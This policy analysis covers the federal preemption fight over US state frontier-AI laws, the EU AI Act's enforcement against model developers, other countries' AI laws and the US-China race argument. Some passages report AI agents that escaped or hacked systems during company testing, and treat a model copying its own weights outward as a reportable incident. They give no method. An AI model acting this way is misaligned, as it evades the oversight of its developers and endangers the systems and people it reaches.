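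Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it on 9 January. She wrote that its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The task force cannot strike down a state law itself. It has to persuade a judge to do so, based on the Constitution or an existing statute.

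The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme that was not used to build networks. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws and missed the deadline. Even so, the threat led Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Like Trump's first-term order on immigration enforcement, the condition is legally doubtful without authority from Congress. But legislators who expect their state to win in court may not want to wait two years for the money.

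Political pressure also stopped a frontier safety bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required public safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The White House's opposition delayed the law by at least a year, but in June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the proposal back.

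On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In doing so, it implicitly admitted that the order could not preempt state AI laws. In June, Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. At the time, Republicans still expected to control both chambers of Congress for at least another six months.

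### The lawsuits so far

The Justice Department has joined two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April xAI challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI made a First Amendment claim and also argued that the law violated the dormant Commerce Clause because it reached any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever it was built. It also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). After *Ross*, the argument about reach looks weak on its own, so xAI would probably have had to rely on *Pike*.

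The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with a different theory, claiming that the law denied people equal protection by requiring some kinds of discrimination and permitting others. Colorado repealed the law in May, before any judge ruled on either theory, and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules that take effect in 2027. The repeal gave the federal government much of what it wanted, though Frankel (2026), in *AI Reporter*, attributes it to industry pressure as well as the legal challenges.

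Minnesota resisted longer. In July xAI sued to block the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in August, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban and found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed.

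Minnesota's victory is weak evidence of how frontier safety laws would fare in court. xAI sued under the First Amendment, and the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

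### The clauses on offer

Several bills would replace these uncertain arguments with express preemption. In March 2026 Blackburn published a draft that would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and most state laws on digital imitations of people. In return, it would impose a federal duty of care on AI developers and add protections for children. Blackburn had objected to the 2025 moratorium partly because it left children and artists exposed, so the draft is consistent with her earlier vote.

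Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and later split it into separate bills. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from establishing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This ban would cover models of every size and expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States would keep their laws of general application, their common law, and their rules on what happens at or after a model's deployment.

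Development and deployment are hard to separate. A transparency report is due when a company releases a model, so a state could argue that the duty survives preemption, even though the report describes tests run months earlier. The draft defines deployment as making a model "available for use", and a court would have to decide whether giving it to the company's own engineers counts. If it does not, states could not regulate the internal use of unreleased models. Trahan's office expected the clause to "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and to displace AB 2013, a California law on training-data summaries. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

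Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification related to that risk;
- reports of safety incidents.

The bill does not define "new". The word could mean duties a state creates after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive. It could also mean any duty the federal act does not impose. Rep. Trahan's office said in July that the clause was aimed at the three existing frontier laws, which suggests the sponsors meant to displace them. Judges often give such statements little weight when the text is unclear, so the companies and the states would probably end up in court.

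Oddly, section 9's list of subjects would stop a state from requiring a developer to report a dangerous training run but would not expressly stop the state from banning the run. The list covers disclosures, audits and incident reports, and a compute cap is none of these. The developer could still argue that the cap conflicted with the federal system or failed the *Pike* test, and it would have a fair chance with either argument.

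On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Trahan has not released the full text, so the last column of this table is provisional.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Trahan's revision |
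|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Ceiling | Ceiling | Floor |
| Expiry | After three years | None | Not yet known |
| State duty to publish a safety framework | Displaced | Probably displaced | Survives if more protective |
| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | Displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| State compute cap | Displaced | Not expressly displaced | Probably survives |
| State pause on data centres | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives |

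Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. SB 53 gives companies longer to report incidents than the FRONTIER Act does, but it protects whistleblowers and the FRONTIER Act does not. If a court compared the laws as a whole, California might keep all of SB 53 or lose all of it. Comparing each duty separately would be more sensible, since California would lose its 15-day deadline but keep its whistleblower section. Congress could prevent years of litigation by specifying that method in the statute.

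Congress may authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, if it does so in unmistakably clear terms. A federal floor that expressly approved stricter state rules on training would therefore remove the strongest objection to them under *Pike*.

### Whether companies would accept duties for one rulebook

Supporters of a federal law often describe a bargain in which companies, which dislike following different rules in every state, would accept binding federal duties if Congress displaced the state ones. This would work only if companies value a single rulebook enough to accept the duties and the people who want those duties are willing to give up state laws.

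Companies prefer a single rulebook. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new laws in 2025. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The estimate is weak evidence of what state laws cost, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

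The patchwork argument is also much stronger for other AI laws than for frontier safety laws. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example of states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also worried that small businesses would leave states where compliance is too difficult. But the three frontier safety laws are nearly the same, and their heaviest duties fall on large companies. Section 9 would displace these three laws and leave nearly all the others in place, so a company troubled by conflicting chatbot rules would gain almost nothing from it.

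OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism" further weakens the bargain. States would adopt closely matching frontier laws, and Congress would later turn the common standard into a national one. The three existing state laws already largely follow this pattern. If companies can get mostly uniform rules this way, they have less reason to accept tougher federal duties in exchange for a single rulebook. All three states will also accept a suitable federal standard for incident reports, so Congress could reduce duplication without preempting state law.

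But state laws that match now may diverge. Illinois copied much of New York's law and then added audits, and New York's new office can write further rules. A company might therefore want a federal ceiling mainly to protect itself from laws that a fourth or fifth state might pass. This is a better reason for preemption than the cost of complying with today's laws, though state officials object to preemption because it would block those future laws.

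Some companies seem willing to accept federal duties. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, which would have required audits every six months. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. CCIA was more guarded. Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one, and the group was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

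State officials, who would have to give up their laws, are much less willing to accept that trade. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court against other state measures. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that in September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting without preempting state laws. Fiefia takes a middle position. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. But he still objected to the freeze, telling a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

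Safety groups share this concern. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but thought its protections did not justify the preemption. In the draft's favor, its audits went further than anything in force in the states, and its freeze would end after three years. Section 9, however, would last until Congress changed it. Congress has rarely agreed on AI, so a permanent ceiling could leave models released in 2032 under rules written in 2027.

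House Democrats' objections matter most in the new Congress. The co-chairs of their AI commission said in June that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix reports. Trahan's move to a federal floor makes the bill easier for these Democrats to support but much less valuable to the companies, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws. Republicans who want a national standard would have less reason to supply the four votes needed in the Senate.

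In June the White House and members of Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), though they had no agreement or bill text. As a compromise on frontier rules, Congress might bar states from adding to a few federal paperwork requirements, such as the format and timing of reports, and set minimum standards for everything else. Companies would get one set of forms, and states could still require stronger safeguards. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

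### If courts struck down the duties but kept the preemption

A ceiling also poses a risk for supporters of regulation, because a company could challenge the federal duties in court after Congress had displaced the state ones. If a judge held that the duty to publish risk assessments was compelled speech but left section 9 in force, neither the federal government nor the states could require much disclosure.

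The outcome would depend on severability, or whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually try to save the rest. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found that an exception to a ban on automated calls violated the First Amendment, so it removed the exception and kept the ban. The FRONTIER Act has no severability section, and when Congress gives no instructions, judges traditionally ask whether it would have passed the remaining provisions on their own. States could argue that Congress agreed to preemption only in exchange for the duties, and the 99 to 1 vote would be useful evidence. But a judge who focused on the text might keep section 9 anyway.

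The danger is real but easy to overstate, because a First Amendment ruling against a federal duty would usually threaten similar state duties even without preemption. The greater loss would be the states' ability to try a different approach. After such a ruling, California might try to require factual test results instead of risk assessments, which would be easier to defend in court, but section 9 could forbid it.

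Congress could solve this problem by adding one sentence under which section 9 lapses if a court strikes down the main federal duties. A floor would achieve nearly the same result, because almost any state requirement is more protective than a federal duty that no longer exists. Neither would help if the duties remained valid but federal officials did not enforce them, though state attorneys general could still sue under the July bill.

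The bill could also create a gap in safety requirements without any lawsuit. Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire auditors. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and displaced SB 53 that day, a large developer could withdraw its California framework and owe no federal one until 1 March 2028. Congress could prevent this by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

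## Binding rules in the European Union and other democracies

While Congress debates whether to override state AI laws, the European Union is already enforcing rules on the same American companies. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives officials more information about frontier models than any American statute does. South Korea has a similar law with very low fines, while Japan and the United Kingdom rely mainly on cooperation.

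### When the EU's stricter duties begin

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many uses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation for officials, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there.

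Additional duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the Commission presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is not a cap, so a company that passes it may keep training as long as it carries out the extra duties.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer that decides on 1 March to start a run of 10^26 operations in April already knows that the run will pass 10^25, so its notice is due by 15 March, before training begins. The FRONTIER Act would not give American officials this advance notice.

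The developer may argue in the notice that its model is less capable than expected for the amount of compute used. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a weak argument doesn't delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This partly solves the problem that efficient developers can build very capable models with less compute.

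In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and its summary of *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the threshold is under review. Raising it to the American figure of 10^26 would let a small office concentrate on fewer models, but officials would no longer automatically learn about models between the two thresholds.

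A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

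### What the code of practice adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it leaves much of the detail open, including what counts as an adequate evaluation. Independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. Other companies have to explain how they will meet the same duties another way.

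The code's safety chapter names four risks that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the developer must define measurable levels of risk in advance and release the model only if every risk is at an acceptable level. Companies still decide what level is acceptable, which is also the main weakness of California's frameworks. But a company will find it harder to relax its standard just before a launch if officials already have a copy.

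Signatories must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report is due by the day the model goes on the EU market, though a company acting in good faith may take another 15 business days if it sends an interim report first. Officials therefore see much more than the summaries California receives, but they may not see it until the model is on the market, and the company does not need their approval to launch.

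The public sees far less, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticizes this limit because it leaves outsiders little to examine.

The code sets different deadlines for reporting an incident, depending on the harm that a model directly or indirectly caused.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
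|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Most of these deadlines are longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow, but the code covers more kinds of incident. A cyberattack can count even if it injures nobody, and so can a model copying its own weights to the outside world.

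The Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025), but it is still subject to the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered model access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the radio station KFGO. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access.

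The AI Office can require a company to hand over information, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It prefers to start with informal talks and to use these powers if those are not enough.

Under *Article 101*, a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $60 million, while the three American states together could fine it up to $3 million for one unreported incident. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, about the size of Google's parent, the EU maximum would be $12 billion. The company may respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and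 the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not postpone any of this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products now start 12 months later than planned, on 2 August 2028. The omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The original Act gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

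The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. In another, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

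The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it privately before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office decided the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In November it asked how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

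On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has used its power to request information under these rules, but it has not yet fined a developer or ordered a model off the market.

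### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the hacks happened during tests. If the exclusion applies to these hacks, the EU's rules would not cover some of the incidents that matter most, because a company's strongest models are often unreleased.

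The other side also has good arguments. In its FAQ, the Commission tells developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the hacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory is strongest if the model involved was already on sale in Europe, because the developer would then already have had a duty to manage its risks.

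Models that a company uses internally raise a similar problem. The FAQ treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to write the software behind a European product might therefore have duties under the Act for that model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and tests them against the exclusions for research. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so only the Court of Justice can settle whether the Act covers such use.

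### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and a system must also meet tests of how advanced and risky it is. Developers of systems that meet these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

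South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in late January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, enough to rent a cluster of 100,000 chips for six minutes at $2 an hour per chip. A developer that ignores its safety duties would first get an order to correct the problem, and would risk the fine only if it ignored the order. Bad publicity in a valuable market is probably a bigger threat to developers than the fine.

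Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law has no compute threshold and no fines. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can advise companies. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty for refusing.

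In the United Kingdom, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in weaker terms. The government had not introduced such a bill by early 2026. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body with strong technical staff that tests models by agreement with their developers.

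| | EU | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | None | None |
| Duties for the most advanced models | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Cooperate with the government | Voluntary testing |
| Rules apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | September 2025 | No frontier bill introduced by early 2026 |
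| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Never | Not applicable |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | About $20,000 | None | None |

Having few veto players does not guarantee a law. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in the UK's 2024 election, so it could probably have passed a frontier AI bill without help from other parties, but it has not done so. The EU's AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It passed because enough of these veto players wanted a law.

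### What a foreign government can do to an American company

Governments have the most power over companies that want to sell to their people. The EU can require a developer to submit documents, open its model to testing and appoint a representative whom officials can contact. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that on 20 July the Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluating models, including through the online interfaces that let outside software use them. Commission staff can therefore test a model without visiting the data centre.

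The Commission can also collect a fine from a company's European business, which matters because American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. A developer with no European offices, customers or assets could therefore largely ignore a fine.

No foreign government can easily stop a training run in Texas, and the Act does not limit training for models that stay off the EU market. An order to withdraw a model would cost the developer its European sales of that model. The developer might train its next model differently to avoid another order, or it might accept the loss and continue. The threat of withdrawal is therefore strongest against companies that depend on European revenue and weakest during a race in which developers care more about being first than about that revenue.

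Europe's need for American models also limits its power. After the US export controls in June forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a European Parliament committee questioned the company about American control over access to frontier AI, according to White. If the Commission withdrew a leading model, European companies would lose it while their American competitors kept it.

### Whether EU rules become world rules

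The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards that companies then follow everywhere. It works best when a company wants access to the European market and finds it too expensive to make a separate version for Europe. In an example from outside AI, Apple adopted a common charging port for its phones worldwide in 2023 after the EU required one.

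Training fits this pattern well because, CSET argues, few developers would train separate models above 10^25 operations for different jurisdictions just to avoid the Act. If Google tests a model for biological risks to satisfy the AI Office, Americans who use the same model also benefit. But many of these developers already ran such tests voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much the Act changed.

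Features, data and launch dates are much easier to vary by region, and in several cases companies have done so:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American debut, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
- In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold a set of AI features from the EU that year, citing the EU's competition rules. They reached European iPhones in April 2025.
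- Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from EU developers in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.
- X agreed in August 2024 to stop using certain posts by EU users to train its Grok chatbot, after the Irish regulator took it to court. It made no such promise to Americans.

OpenAI made the closest thing to a worldwide change in these early disputes. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. That same week it gave users everywhere the option to keep their conversations out of training, but said the feature had been in development for months and was not a response to the ban.

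These disputes all concerned privacy or competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, Bertuzzi (2026) expects that some frontier models may reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. A delay that short would not support the industry's warnings of serious damage or the hope that Brussels can set the pace of AI development.

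EU rules can also spread if other governments copy them, but the record is mixed. South Korea adopted a broad AI law soon after the EU did, but its threshold of 10^26 matches the American figure. Japan chose a law without penalties. California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the EU code largely keeps them private. EU leaders renewed their push for a global agreement after the American midterms, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, so they do not seem to think their own law is enough.

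The claim is therefore about half right. The Act can improve testing and security for models that companies sell everywhere, because a model's weights are equally secure wherever its users live. It has much less effect on models that a developer keeps in-house, and it cannot make an American company publish or delay anything outside Europe.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration treats European technology rules as attacks on American companies. In August 2025 it accused the Commission of forcing American developers to sign the code of practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That month Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's digital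 rules, from entering the United States.

The dispute intensified again in July 2026, just before the Commission gained its AI enforcement powers. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under competition rules, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared Washington would see enforcement of the AI Act the same way.

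So far this pressure has not stopped the rules for general-purpose models. They took effect on schedule, and the Commission sent its first requests within weeks. The omnibus did delay the high-risk rules after dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their campaign explains the delay more simply than American threats do, and the technical standards that companies needed were also late. But the Commission has yet to make the hardest decisions, such as whether to impose a large fine on OpenAI.

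### How the EU rules fare on the four tests

The EU does best on legal power. The Act gives the Commission express authority over anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so it does not have to stretch an old statute as Biden did. The main uncertainty is how this authority applies to unreleased models. The EU's institutions have also already agreed on binding rules and enacted them. A compute cap would need new legislation, and after the omnibus there is little sign that member governments want much stricter rules.

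Enforcement is more doubtful. The AI Office has to compete with rich companies for experts, though it can consult a panel of 60 scientists and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, mentioned the office's "lack of capacities" when he urged it not to waste effort on niche concerns. An open letter to EU leaders in November warned that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. Its signatories wanted officials to be able to verify these claims, including how much compute a company had used.

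Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the pattern of enforcement for years. That period ends in early February 2027. If the Commission opened formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic before then, that would be a sign that it is willing to risk American retaliation, even if a decision took much longer.

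The Act is durable, because repealing it would take a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and the member governments. The omnibus shows that they can still weaken or delay parts of the law when enough of them agree. American threats can influence enforcement more easily, because the Commission can avoid a trade dispute by choosing another round of talks over a fine, without amending the Act.

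## China, export controls and the case for an international agreement

The EU can fine an American developer that sells in Europe, but no Western government has much power over a Chinese developer that trains and sells at home. This difference underlies the main political objection to a US compute cap, which is that China would take the lead if only American companies had to slow down.

### The race argument

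The objection combines four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. A cap would slow American companies.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down.
3. They would therefore catch up.
4. That would be worse than the risk the cap reduces.

A cap would slow American companies, as intended, by an amount that depends on where it is set. If compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a cap fixed at the size of today's largest runs would slow companies to about 44% of their present pace. The Sanders–Casar cap is lower, so it would also set them back at the start by about two years of algorithmic gains.

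Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If new American models stopped improving and Chinese developers kept up their current pace, Chinese models would catch up in seven months. If American companies slowed to 44% of their current pace, catching up would take about a year (7 ÷ 0.56 = 12.5 months).

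Even short delays could use up the lead. Dario Amodei proposes waiting up to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and three such waits could use up a seven-month lead. He accepts that any deliberate slowing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The race argument hardly applies to incident reports, because they don't delay any model.

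### How large the American lead is

The gap between American and Chinese AI looked small in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September the model had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University still called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

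By November the US lead seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the same company's index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The article suggests that the gap, which was three to six months in September, could reach nine months.

A single index can hide large differences between skills. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on cyberattack tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That result was out of date by October, when The Next Web reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor scored 33%.

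The evidence supports an American lead of several months that can shrink or grow by half within a season. An American pause of a few weeks would therefore reduce the lead only slightly, but a pause of a year or more could eliminate it if Chinese developers kept their pace.

### Chips and distillation

Chinese developers might not keep their pace, because they have mostly relied on American chips to train their models. They either bought these chips before the controls tightened or rented them abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

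Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, and each American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Trump made this point on 20 November, when he said that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

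Some Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious campaigns to extract abilities from advanced American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. American companies have since made copying harder, partly by hiding the reasoning steps their models write before answering, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the change.

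If the American agencies are right, the race argument is weaker, because a company that learns from American models would also slow down when those models stopped improving. It could still close most of the gap by copying models already on sale, but would find it harder to pull ahead. If the Chinese laboratories are right, they would keep making progress during an American pause. Politicians who say both that China copies American models and that it would race ahead without them need to explain where its new ideas would come from.

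### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk a cap reduces depends on what people fear. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. This argument is strong if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI, but much weaker if the main danger is that developers lose control of their models, since an escaped American model could do as much damage as a Chinese one.

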